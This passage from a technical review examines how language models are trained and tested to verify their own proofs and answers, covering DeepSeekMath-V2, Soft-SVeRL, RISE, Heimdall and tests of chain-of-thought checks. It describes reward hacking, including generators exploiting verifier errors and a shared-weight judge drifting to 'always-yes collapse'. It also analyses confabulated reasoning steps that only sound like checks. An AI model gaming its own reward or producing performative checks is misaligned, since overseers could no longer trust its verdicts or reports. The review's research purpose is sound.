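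| 0 | The real fatal fault, score 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | No faults, score 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a minor gap adds 0.12 to the reward, and repairing it adds another 0.38. The best strategy is to find the gap while reasoning and fix it before writing the final proof, and the prompt includes this instruction. This gives the generator a more direct incentive to check its work while reasoning than a separate verification task does. But as in the one-pass design of Pan and colleagues, a single reward covers both parts of the response.

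Nobody outside the system confirms the generator's self-assessment, so "accurate" means that the generator agrees with the verifier, even where the verifier is wrong. In each round, the team trains the verifier first, then copies it to create the generator and trains only the copy on proofs. Training the generator therefore can't make the verifier more lenient, but the generator can still learn to exploit the verifier's errors.

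### Replacing the human graders

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler, so the verifier needs new graded proofs to keep up. Human grading gets slower for the same reason. Shao and colleagues automated it in three steps:

1. The verifier writes n independent critiques of a new proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes m assessments, and the critique counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
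3. If at least k valid critiques give the lowest score found, the proof gets that score as its label. If no critique contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a label of 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose n is 8 and k is 2. Six critiques approve the 805 proof, and two score it 0 because it doesn't rule out smaller multiples. If the meta-verifier confirms both objections, the label is 0, even though the other six critiques missed the gap. The procedure works because confirming a fault is easier than finding one, so many unreliable critiques can produce a better label than any one of them.

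In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but don't report the rate of agreement. The procedure labels a proof 0 only if there is confirmed evidence of a fault, and labels it 1 if no fault is found. If the verifier can't detect some kind of error, more critiques won't help, and the procedure will train the next verifier to accept proofs containing that error as correct.

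### Competition results and later use

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a gold-medal score. It also reached the gold level on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with 73.8% of the points, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs.

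These scores came from a large search. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each, 4,096 in all. It then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. The trained generator did all the writing and judging, so its verdicts were good enough to guide a search. But Shao and colleagues don't report a generator trained without the self-assessment reward, so we can't tell how much that reward contributed.

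*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's next general model, describes an experimental variant called Speciale, whose training included the dataset and rewards from DeepSeekMath-V2. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the search procedure when its 30-billion-parameter model attempts proofs, with 128 proofs and 64 checks of each.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), from a team at NVIDIA, gives the fullest account of a later system, which scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one above the gold-medal threshold. The team largely followed DeepSeek's rewards when training one copy of their model by reinforcement learning, but gave the proof a weight of 1 and the self-assessment a weight of 0. They taught another copy to judge through ordinary fine-tuning, in which 57% of the examples were critiques of proofs and 13% were assessments of critiques or self-assessments.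 So a system can reach gold without rewarding the generator for honesty about its own proof, though this one had separate judges to make up for a poor self-assessment. The team didn't compare their weighting with DeepSeek's.

Their search accepted a proof only if two copies of the model each gave it a full score eight times. On a set of 30 practice problems, 25 proofs passed this test. A jury of three models from other companies gave 23 of them full marks and one 6 out of 7. The remaining proof got 0 because it relied on a false symmetry, and a counterexample refuted its answer. A third copy of the model had also given this proof eight full scores, for a total of 24. DeepSeek's labelling rule would have marked it correct if its verifier had missed the error as consistently.

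An independent jury doesn't always solve this problem. At the IMO, both the system's judges and the outside jury estimated a total of about 32 points. The difference from the official score of 30 came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, which human graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot.

### Checklists for open tasks

Outside mathematics, a response can meet some requirements and miss others, and there may be no single best answer. For general tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with a model that scores each response against a rubric for its prompt. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied a similar approach at Cohere, in which a language model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions and a judge answers each one. If a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", a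 response that meets two of the three requirements scores 2/3.

A checklist makes the reward less noisy when the judge's mistakes are independent. With K questions, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K). For five questions, the standard deviation is at most 0.22, compared with at most 0.5 for one verdict on the whole response. The drawback is that an incomplete response still earns partial credit. Adding questions reduces the noise, but it doesn't remove this bias or correct for a judge that approves too much.

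Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on instructions whose requirements a program could check. They kept the program out of training and used it only to measure the result on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 such prompts. With a separate 20-billion-parameter judge, the model's score rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with checklists and to 80.8% with a single verdict on the whole response. With a 120-billion-parameter judge, the score was 85.0% with checklists and 85.6% with a single verdict, so checklists helped only with the weaker judge. For comparison, training with the program itself raised the score to 88.9%.

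### When the model's own verdict becomes its reward

A separate judge costs compute, and a developer may not have one better than the model in training. It is tempting to let the model answer the checklist questions about its own responses. But the same weights then produce both the response y and its reward R, and the average reward can rise in two ways:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)]$$

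Here π_θ is the model with weights θ. The first term on the right makes highly scored responses more likely, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The last term raises the scores of responses the model already writes. It is zero when the judge is separate, because updating the model leaves the judge unchanged. If the model and the judge share weights, a model that meets 70% of its requirements can raise its average reward from 0.7 to 1 without improving its responses, by answering "yes" every time it judges.

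The model also tends to make the same mistakes when judging responses as when writing them. If it has wrongly learned that *1984* is a travel guide, it may recommend the book to someone who asked for a travel guide and then approve the recommendation. It is therefore most likely to wrongly approve the responses it writes most easily.

Dash and colleagues call the end state, in which the judge approves every response, "always-yes collapse". When they trained the generator and judge together on the judge's own scores, IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. Accuracy probably falls before the collapse, while the increasingly lenient judge still scores some bad responses above good ones. After the collapse, GRPO has no signal to reverse the loss.

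Another of their experiments helps separate the effect of a weak judge from that of a judge that changes during training. They used a frozen copy of the initial model as the judge. After 200 steps the trained model scored 73.8%, almost exactly its starting score, so training with the frozen judge neither improved the model nor visibly harmed it. The large drop in score appeared only when the judge could change along with the model.

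### Holding the judge in place

The proposed remedy, Soft-SVeRL, keeps the shared weights and adds several safeguards. The model answers each checklist question several times, and the share of "yes" votes determines whether the response counts as meeting that requirement. The model also practises judging on a fixed collection of examples with known labels and on its own recent responses, which are labelled by its own votes when these are clear enough. With eight votes, six or more "yes" votes produce the label "yes", three or fewer produce "no", and the method discards examples with four or five.

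The last safeguard is a penalty for "yes" votes on responses that failed at least one requirement. This directly opposes the drift towards leniency, but it is blunt. If a response has three good bullet points about Paris and also contains the word "travel", the penalty discourages the correct "yes" votes on the bullet points too. That may be why a smaller penalty worked better:

| Setting, after 100 steps of training | IFEval (%) |
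|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89 |
| Labelled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77 |
| Labelled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56 |
| The model's own recent responses added, three votes | 76.27 |
| The same, eight votes | 77.02 |

The best version gained 3.1 points, a little over a third of the 8.5-point gain from a separate 20-billion-parameter judge, although that judge had 200 steps. Each change in the table adds less than one point, so the ranking of the safeguards is uncertain. These runs were also much shorter than the 400-step run that collapsed, so leniency could still develop later. The method still relies on outside labels, since all the versions in the table train on examples with known labels. The experiments cover only one model and one kind of task.

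### When a verdict needs an outside label

The danger of a lenient judge depends on how training uses its verdicts. RISE can use the same weights for solving and judging because the answer key determines which verdicts are rewarded. In the naive version of Soft-SVeRL, the verdict sets the reward for the response, so approving a response raises the reward even if the response is wrong.

If a verdict sets the reward, developers should therefore either use a judge that the current update can't change or keep training the judge on labels from outside the model. A frozen judge prevents the drift but may be too weak for the model to learn anything from its verdicts. Improving the judge also requires outside labels, which should cover the model's recent responses because an old collection won't contain the model's newest mistakes.

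Approvals need these labels as much as rejections do. DeepSeek's second check examines only the faults alleged in a critique, and its automated procedure can send a disputed proof to an expert but never one with no reported faults. A false proof passed 24 checks at NVIDIA, so it would be sensible to have people also grade a random sample of the unanimous approvals.

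## Measuring whether the model judges solutions better

A judge can fail by accepting wrong solutions or by rejecting right ones, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it makes each error. Most evidence that verification training produces better judges consists of such figures. Some reported gains are very large, but a model could achieve part of them without learning to examine a solution.

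### Two error rates and a base rate

Evaluating a stand-alone judge takes two measurements: the share a of correct solutions that it accepts, and the share c of incorrect solutions that it accepts. The usual summary figures follow from these two and from the base rate p, the share of correct solutions in the set:

$$\text{accuracy} = pa + (1-p)(1-c)$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{a + (1-c)}{2}$$

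$$\text{precision} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)c}$$

Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, so users can use it to decide how far to trust an approval. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones. If 50 of 100 solutions are correct, it accepts 45 correct and 15 incorrect solutions. If only 10 are correct, it accepts 9 correct and 27 incorrect solutions, so most of its approvals are mistakes.

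| Base rate | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy of rejecting everything (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 80 | 50 | 80 | 75 |
| One tenth | 72 | 90 | 80 | 25 |

At the lower base rate, this fairly useful judge has lower plain accuracy than one that rejects every solution without reading it. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50% on any set.

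Balanced accuracy still hides the difference between the two errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, finds that model-based judges generally lean towards accepting. It also cites an exception, AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Its balanced accuracy is 79.4%, almost the same as that of the judge in the example. At a base rate of one tenth, though, its precision would be 77% instead of 25%. (The wrong solutions in that test were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easier to spot than natural mistakes.)

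Published error figures are also easy to misread. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports the errors a language model made when judging 500 answers to MATH500 problems. The judge accepted 168 wrong answers (33.6%) and rejected 81 right ones (16.2%). These percentages are shares of all 500 answers, but *Checking the Checkers* repeats them simply as false positives and false negatives. A reader could easily mistake them for the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of right answers rejected, which are both higher. At least 81 answers were right, so at most 419 were wrong, and the judge accepted at least 40% of those. By the same reasoning, it rejected at least 24% of the right answers. Overall, it judged 251 of the 500 answers correctly, about as many as random guessing would.

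Researchers can report the AUC if a judge gives graded scores or if they average several of its verdicts. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. It doesn't depend on the proportion of solutions that are correct or on the score the judge requires to accept one. But the two solutions usually come from different problems, so a judge can get a good AUC by recognising which problems are hard.

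This could affect even the modest AUC of 0.64 that MiMo-v2.5-Pro achieved in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) when distinguishing its own wrong programs that had passed the tests from its correct ones. For the two models in that experiment, about four in five of these wrong programs came from tasks with no correct program to compare them with, so the judges may have been recognising tasks with weak tests.

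### RISE against a fixed verdict

The reported gains from RISE are much larger in judging than in solving. Average verdict accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 26.8% after solving-only training and 74.5% after RISE for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It was 35.8% and 74.3% for the 3-billion model, and 46.6% and 69.2% for the 7-billion model. The corresponding gains in solving were about one point or less.

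Each model judged its own solutions, so the share that were correct was its own solving accuracy. On AIME 2024, the smallest RISE model solved 2.9% of the problems and judged 85.0% of its solutions correctly. Rejecting every solution would have scored up to 97.1%. Ratings took three values, and a judge that always answered −0.5 would be wrong about any solution with no boxed answer, which requires −1. Liu and colleagues penalised missing boxes in training and report that very few responses reached the length limit, so this judge would probably have scored close to 97%.

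The solving-only model got just 5.0% of its verdicts right on the same benchmark, where it solved 2.1% of the problems. One possible reason is that it recognised wrong solutions but gave them −1 instead of −0.5, which counts as a mismatch. Its other results make this unlikely. A judge that rates every solution 1 scores exactly the model's solving accuracy, and the solving-only model came close to that everywhere:

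| Benchmark | Problems solved (%) | Verdicts right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 55.3 | 54.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 25.9 | 30.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.5 | 23.0 |
| Minerva | 17.4 | 21.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The two larger solving-only models show nearly the same pattern, with averages only 3.3 and 4.9 points above their solving accuracy. Pan and colleagues also found this pattern early in FABSVer's training, when the rewards for answers and for verdicts were almost identical.

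The baseline in the RISE comparison is therefore a judge that accepts almost every solution, on benchmarks where most solutions are wrong. A model could improve on it by a wide margin just by rejecting more solutions. Rejecting every solution would have given the smallest RISE model an average of up to 75.6%, slightly more than the 74.5% it achieved. The same strategy would have given the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models at most 66.5% and 57.1%, which is at least 8 and 12 points below what they achieved.

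A stricter test compares the model on each benchmark with always accepting or always rejecting, whichever scores higher. A judge with no information about the problems or solutions can't beat this baseline on average, even if it chooses between the two verdicts at random.

| Benchmark | 1.5B: verdicts right (%) | 1.5B: better fixed verdict (%) | 3B: verdicts right (%) | 3B: better fixed verdict (%) | 7B: verdicts right (%) | 7B: better fixed verdict (%) |
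|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.9 | 54.6 | 81.0 | 64.3 | 83.8 | 74.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 57.5 | 72.5 | 55.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 74.9 | 80.2 | 73.6 | 73.4 | 65.9 | 63.3 |
| Minerva | 66.0 | 82.8 | 56.1 | 73.8 | 48.6 | 65.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 85.0 | 97.1 | 86.3 | 92.1 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| Average | 74.5 | 77.4 | 74.3 | 72.2 | 69.2 | 69.4 |

The RISE models clearly beat the better fixed verdict on MATH500 at all three sizes and on AMC 2023 at the two larger sizes. The two larger models roughly match it on OlympiadBench. On Minerva and AIME 2024, all three models score below it, by up to 18 points.

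A judge that falls short may still have skill, as in the example with a base rate of one tenth. Plain accuracy on that benchmark can't show whether it does.

### What the missing figures could be

Liu and colleagues report verdict accuracy by benchmark in their appendix, but neither they nor Pan and colleagues report it separately for correct and incorrect solutions. Solving accuracy and verdict accuracy together still limit what those two figures could be.

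On MATH500, the smallest RISE model solved 54.6% of the problems and got 75.9% of its verdicts right. At one extreme, it could have accepted every correct solution and caught 47% of the incorrect ones; at the other, it could have caught every incorrect solution and accepted 56% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore between 73% and 78%. The same calculation puts the solving-only model between 49% and 58%. So RISE made this model better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, however much of the reported gain came from the model becoming less lenient.

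The limits are looser for the larger models. On MATH500, the 3-billion-parameter model's balanced accuracy was between 73% and 85% after RISE, compared with 51% to 73% after solving-only training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the ranges are 68% to 89% and 53% to 84%, so an improvement is likely but not certain. For the smallest RISE model on AIME 2024, the range is 44% to 92%, which is almost uninformative, because there are so few correct solutions that how often the model accepts them hardly affects the score.

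These calculations can't rule out the difficulty shortcut, since MATH500 contains both easy and hard problems.

Jiang and colleagues did report the two classes separately for PAG. The rejection rates given earlier for their 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH500 give a balanced accuracy of 78.5%. This is near the top of the range for the RISE model of the same size, though PAG started from an instruction-tuned model and RISE from a base model.

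FABSVer passes the fixed-verdict test more convincingly. Its average verdict accuracy was 79.8%, 77.0% and 73.7% at the three sizes. At every size, it beat the more accurate fixed verdict on MATH500, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, but on Minerva it fell short by 17 to 20 points, much as RISE did. Both methods trained their models on competition problems from MATH, so the models may not have learned to recognize mistakes on Minerva problems.

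Pan and colleagues report that FABSVer's verdicts are 2.7 to 5.3 points better than RISE's, but FABSVer's judge only has to choose between "correct" and "incorrect", while RISE's must also pick the right kind of "incorrect". Replacing the reference model during training also accounts for part of the lead. Without this replacement, FABSVer's averages were 78.1%, 70.8% and 71.1%, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored below RISE.

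Base rates also distort comparisons between models. RISE's smallest model, the weakest solver of the three, has the highest average verdict accuracy, but it also has the most wrong solutions to reject. GPT-4o averaged 57.8% on its own solutions, but it had solved 48.0% of the problems, so a tendency to reject solutions would have helped its accuracy less.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Math-Shepherd, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, judge the RISE models' solutions. The RISE models judged them more accurately than either. This comparison is fairer because all the models judged the same solutions, but the RISE models still had an advantage, since training had shown them how often their own solutions were wrong.

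### Judging another model's solutions

Giving every judge the same collection of solutions keeps the base rate constant. Chen and colleagues did this in the test described earlier, with benchmark solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Training only on judging beat training only on solving at every size:

| Model | Verdicts right after solving-only training (%) | Verdicts right after judging-only training (%) | Difference (points) |
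|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.95 | 62.31 | 16.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 55.19 | 65.69 | 10.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 68.84 | 69.50 | 0.66 |

Each model had practised only on its own solutions, so the skill carried over to a stranger's.

The size of the benefit is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues don't state what share of the test solutions was correct, so the models' accuracy can't be compared with that of always giving the same verdict. The smallest model started at 45.58%, worse than a coin toss. It may have favoured the rarer verdict or failed to give a readable one, and either problem would be easier to fix than poor judgement. At 7 billion parameters, practice at judging improved accuracy by less than one point more than practice at solving did, so there is little reason to assume that the large gains in small models would carry over to big ones.

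### Heimdall, a model trained only to judge

Heimdall (Shi and Jin, ByteDance, April 2025) shows how much better the results can be when a strong reasoning model trains only on judging solutions. Shi and Jin collected 16 solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B for each competition problem and applied the difficulty filter described earlier.

Training raised Heimdall's accuracy at judging AIME 2024 solutions from 62.5% to 94.5%. It took fewer than 20 training steps to pass o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that scored 80.9%. Accuracy rose quickly at first, while the length of the critiques fluctuated. Later, accuracy rose more slowly and the critiques kept getting longer.

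Sampling many verdicts on each solution and taking the majority raised accuracy to about 97.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.0% on AIME 2025, which Shi and Jin had not used to choose the checkpoint. The rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions both fell as the number of verdicts grew. Voting can't remove an error that the judge makes most of the time, so the remaining errors are probably on solutions that it consistently misjudges.

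Heimdall's result holds up better than RISE's when compared with giving every solution the same verdict. The solver got 54.2% of its AIME 2025 attempts right, so accepting all of them would have scored about 54%. Heimdall's 89.9% on solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro is less impressive than it looks, because that model solved most of the problems. If it solved 85% of them, for example, accepting every solution would have scored 85%.

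Shi and Jin also tested Heimdall on ten proofs, a kind of task it had not been trained on. Experts found two of the proofs valid and eight invalid. Heimdall accepted both valid proofs and found problems in seven of the invalid ones. It therefore scored 90%, but rejecting all ten would have scored 80%, so the two correct acceptances matter more than the total, though two proofs are a very small sample.

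These results are for a dedicated judge, so they don't show that a model can judge as well when a ninth or a fifth of its training prompts are judging tasks.

### Choosing among sampled answers

In practice, a judge's verdicts can help choose among several sampled answers to the same problem. This is also a good test of judging, because a judge that has only learned to recognise hard problems will give every answer the same verdict.

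Liu and colleagues combined the RISE models' verdicts with a majority vote. On the most natural reading of their formula, an answer that n samples give, and that the model accepts s times, gets the weight

$$n \cdot \frac{2 + s}{n + 4}$$

Suppose two of four samples give 828 in the remainder problem, one gives 805 and one gives 782. The model accepts 805 and rejects the rest. The weight of 828 is 2 × 2/6, or 0.67, and that of 805 is 3/5, or 0.60, so 828 still wins even though it is wrong. With four samples, the verdicts can only break ties under this formula, never overturn a clear lead.

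At four samples, the verdicts raised average accuracy by 0.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, which is negligible, and by 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, which is respectable for a tie-breaker. But the four extra verdicts also take compute, so a vote over more than four samples would be a fairer baseline.

Chen and colleagues also ran their voting experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model after judging-only training. The table shows how many points the verdicts added to a plain vote over 32 samples:

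| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| Solving only | 0.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| Judging only | +3.4 | +1.2 | +1.4 | 0.0 |

Before the model practiced judging solutions, its verdicts made no difference or did harm. After practice, they were slightly useful, though the gain on AIME was only one problem out of 30. On Minerva, practice only stopped the verdicts from doing harm.

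Heimdall's verdicts were worth far more. Shi and Jin scored each distinct answer by its average verdict, minus a penalty for answers with little evidence behind them:

$$\bar{r}_i - \alpha\,\frac{\ln(NM)}{N_i M + 1}$$

Here N is the number of solutions, M is the number of verdicts on each, N_i is the number of solutions that give answer i, and α is 0.1. With 64 solutions and 16 verdicts on each, the penalty is about 0.04 for an answer that appears once and about 0.004 for one that appears ten times. A rare answer can therefore be selected if the judge consistently accepts it. The RISE formula makes this difficult.

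On AIME 2025, majority voting levelled off at 70%. Selecting solutions with Heimdall reached 83.3%, which is four more problems out of 30, and a perfect judge would have reached 93.3%. Heimdall's result required 256 solutions per problem and 64 verdicts per solution, or 16,384 verdicts per problem.

Four of the problems had only one correct solution among the 256. Heimdall identified it for one problem and missed it for the other three. When correct solutions are this rare, a judge that accepts even one in 200 wrong solutions would approve more wrong solutions than correct ones.

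### Why Critique-Coder's verdicts didn't help

Ruan and colleagues found that using a model's critiques to choose among its own programs did not improve accuracy. Their 4-billion-parameter Critique-Coder wrote ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and then 64 critiques of each program. They chose the program with the most favourable verdicts and broke ties by taking the one with the shortest critiques.

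The researchers attribute this failure to the judge seeing only the finished program. They cite earlier studies in which models could not reliably assess their final outputs without the reasoning behind them or some outside signal. They argue that critique practice works by improving the reasoning before the answer, so a failure at judging finished programs is not evidence against critique practice.

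Missing reasoning is probably not the main cause. Heimdall's verdicts were very accurate even though it also didn't see the solver's chain of thought, only a summary that was sometimes one sentence long. Critique-Coder also practiced on finished programs, so the test closely matched its training. And unlike a one-sentence summary, which may leave out the whole argument, a program contains every step the computer will carry out.

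Other differences between the two methods could explain the result better. Critique-Coder practised on programs by another model, whose mistakes may differ from its own. The lenient labels described earlier also rewarded it for accepting programs that failed only on unusual cases or ran too slowly on large inputs. Among ten programs by a fairly strong solver, the bad ones are likely to have those same faults.

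The difficulty shortcut may also have contributed. Ruan and colleagues don't describe a filter like Heimdall's, and a judge that relies on the shortcut can't choose among ten attempts at one problem.

Taking 64 critiques doesn't help with any of these faults, because the model tends to repeat them in each critique. Even different models share many of their errors. According to *Checking the Checkers*, nine frontier judges together provide only about as much information as two independent votes. Taking 64 critiques from one small model may well provide less.

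Ruan and colleagues could test their explanation directly by having Critique-Coder judge the same ten programs with and without the reasoning that produced them. If its choices improved only when it saw the reasoning, that would support their explanation.

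## Telling a check that works from words that only sound like one

A check inside a chain of thought has no label, so researchers have to infer its effect from its wording, the answers before and after it, or what happens when they alter it. Most of the evidence so far comes from released reasoning models, with no comparison between models trained on verification tasks and models that weren't.

### Confirming checks and idle checks

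A check can work even if it doesn't change the answer. Suppose the model answers the remainder problem with 805, confirms with two divisions that the number fits, and keeps its answer. This is a confirming check, because the same divisions would have exposed the mistake if the model had answered 828. An idle check, such as restating that the number meets both conditions, would not have revealed that 828 was wrong.

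When the answer is right, a check that works and words that only sound like one can look the same, because they differ in what the model would have done with a wrong answer. Measuring the repair rate f from the earlier formula therefore requires wrong answers, and strong solvers produce few of them.

### Counting keywords

Counting phrases such as "wait" and "let me verify" can't distinguish real checks from other uses of those words, and it misses checks that the model doesn't announce. Stronger tests can also rely on keywords. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how each reasoning step affects the answer, but it identifies verification steps by cues such as "check" and "substitute".

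Having a language model read the text may not solve this problem. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models classify 300 responses by how the written reasoning differed from the internal state of the model that wrote it. Each pair of judges agreed on 77% to 82% of the responses, but the majority label matched the one derived from the internal state only 24% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that empty reasoning looks like real reasoning in the text. That may be right, but some of the disagreement comes from comparing different things, since the judges labelled whole responses and the internal-state labels apply to single steps.

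### Comparing the answers before and after

A more informative test compares the answers a model gives at different points in its chain of thought. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) applied this test to eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B. Each model wrote 3,427 responses to problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, OlympiadBench and MATH500. A language model marked every line containing a candidate answer, and a rule-based program graded each candidate. Human raters accepted 94% of the marks in a sample of 100 responses.

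Kang and colleagues define a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning that a right answer stayed right or a wrong answer stayed the same. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, yet final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first ones.

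The share of confirmatory reflections is a poor measure of how well a model checks. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 80 of 100 problems, and it reflects four times on each problem. If the first reflection corrects half of the 20 wrong answers and nothing else changes, only 10 of the 400 reflections are corrective. The other 390, or 97.5%, are confirmatory, even though the model has halved its errors.

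The small gain in accuracy is better evidence. Qwen3-8B averaged 84.7% on the five benchmarks. If its gain was within the reported range, reasoning after the first answer corrected 8% to 19% of the wrong ones, after subtracting the right ones it made wrong. The checking was weak, but it had some effect.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind PAG, report worse results in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"). They compared the first full solution in a chain of thought with the later alternatives. On AIME 2025 problems, excluding cases where both solutions were right, the later solutions went from right to wrong in 13.0% to 18.8% of cases and from wrong to right in 4.3% to 7.1%. These figures imply that later solutions corrected only 5% to 8% of the wrong first ones. We can't calculate the share of right first solutions that were followed by wrong ones, because the figures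 exclude those that were followed by right ones.

### Checks before the first candidate answer

Neither comparison covers what the model does before it first states an answer. To solve the remainder problem, a model can write the number as 89k + 4 and look for the smallest k that makes it a multiple of 23. Suppose it writes that 89 leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 23, notices that the remainder is actually 20, and then finds k = 9 and the answer 805. The check prevented a wrong answer, but Kang and colleagues' method records a right first answer and no correction.

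Each model produced between 52% and 83% of its tokens before its first candidate answer. On harder problems the first candidate appeared later, so this test may leave out the checks most likely to matter.

The gap also limits what the test can show about reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues compared two MiroMind-M1 reasoning models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 in the 32-billion one, while the contribution of later reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improves the first answer. But catching more mistakes before the first answer would also make that answer more accurate, so the models may have become better at checking during that stage without the test detecting it.

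### Why reflection-rich examples still help

If reflections seldom change the answer, removing them from training data should do little harm. Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on correct solutions from stronger reasoning models. They made six versions of the data, cutting the reasoning off at the first candidate answer in one version, the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. Every version had 28 million tokens, so the one with the shortest solutions covered 6,754 problems and the one with the longest covered 3,405.

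Models trained on the longest version of Qwen3-8B's solutions were 4.05 points more accurate on average than those trained on the shortest. They also wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response, but reflection after the first answer accounted for only 0.3 points of the gain. Better first answers accounted for the other 3.75.

The researchers suggest that reflections often approach the same problem in another way, and that seeing several approaches helps a model solve new problems on the first attempt. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not compare reflections with longer solutions that repeat one approach.

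Training models on successful corrections didn't teach them to correct their own errors. In a further experiment on about 6,000 problems, Kang and colleagues varied the share of training solutions with a corrected error from 0% to 100%. After a wrong candidate answer, the chance that the next candidate was right stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend. Overall accuracy hardly changed either.

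### Following the probability of the answer

A model may settle on an answer before writing it down. To detect this, Li and colleagues passed the model's hidden state at the end of each reasoning step through the output layer, a method called the logit lens. This gives a probability for the correct answer at each step. They tested nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven reasoning benchmarks.

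They treated a model as committed if the probability was above 0.3 and compared this with whether the answer had already appeared in the text. The two agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. Of the 168,302 mismatches their detectors recorded, 58.0% were "confabulated steps", at which the probability moved by less than 0.02. In one response by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the probability exceeded 0.8 from the first step, but the model wrote more than 30 further steps, including "Let me verify by tracing the path".

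Li and colleagues examined 314 responses containing 1,704 confabulated steps and found that the committed answer never changed during any of them. They argue that if the steps had been real checks, at least some would have led to revisions.

Selecting only steps that change the answer's probability by less than 0.02 almost guarantees this result. If 805 has a probability of 0.85, it stays above 0.83 after a confabulated step, so all other answers together have less than 0.17 and none can overtake it. The top answer can change only in a near tie, such as 0.41 for 805 and 0.40 for 828, but the average probability at the selected steps was 0.851. A check that overturned a high-probability answer would have moved the probability by far more than 0.02, so that step would not have been in the sample.

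One finding in the sample doesn't follow from the selection rule. At 90.1% of the steps, the probability moved by less than 0.001, well under the limit. But a check that confirms an already probable answer would also barely change the probability.

The definition of a mismatch also excludes many checks. If the right answer is in the text and its probability is high, the two measures agree, so a later check of that answer isn't a mismatch. Confabulated steps with a high probability must therefore come before the model writes the answer, and many are part of the derivation.

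A step can also contain real reasoning when the probability stays flat. In one response, Qwen2.5-14B used the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to derive a minimum value of 16, but the measured probability of 16 was still 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 at the next step, which only restated the result. If the probability had also been near zero one step before the derivation, the derivation would have met the definition of a confabulated step.

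### Altering the step

Changing a step and measuring the effect gives more direct evidence of whether the answer depends on that step. Zhao and colleagues stop the chain of thought after a given step and add the words "The final result is", which forces the model to answer at once. They record the probability the model then assigns to the answer it gave after its full chain of thought. They repeat this after changing the numbers by 1, 2 or 3 in the step, in the text before it, or in both. If a step contains no numbers, they delete it instead.

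Their True-Thinking Score is

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|P_{11} - P_{10}| + |P_{01} - P_{00}|\right)$$

The first subscript of P is 1 if the earlier text is intact and 0 if it is altered, and the second does the same for the step. For a check of 805, the probabilities might be:

| Earlier text | Check intact | Check altered |
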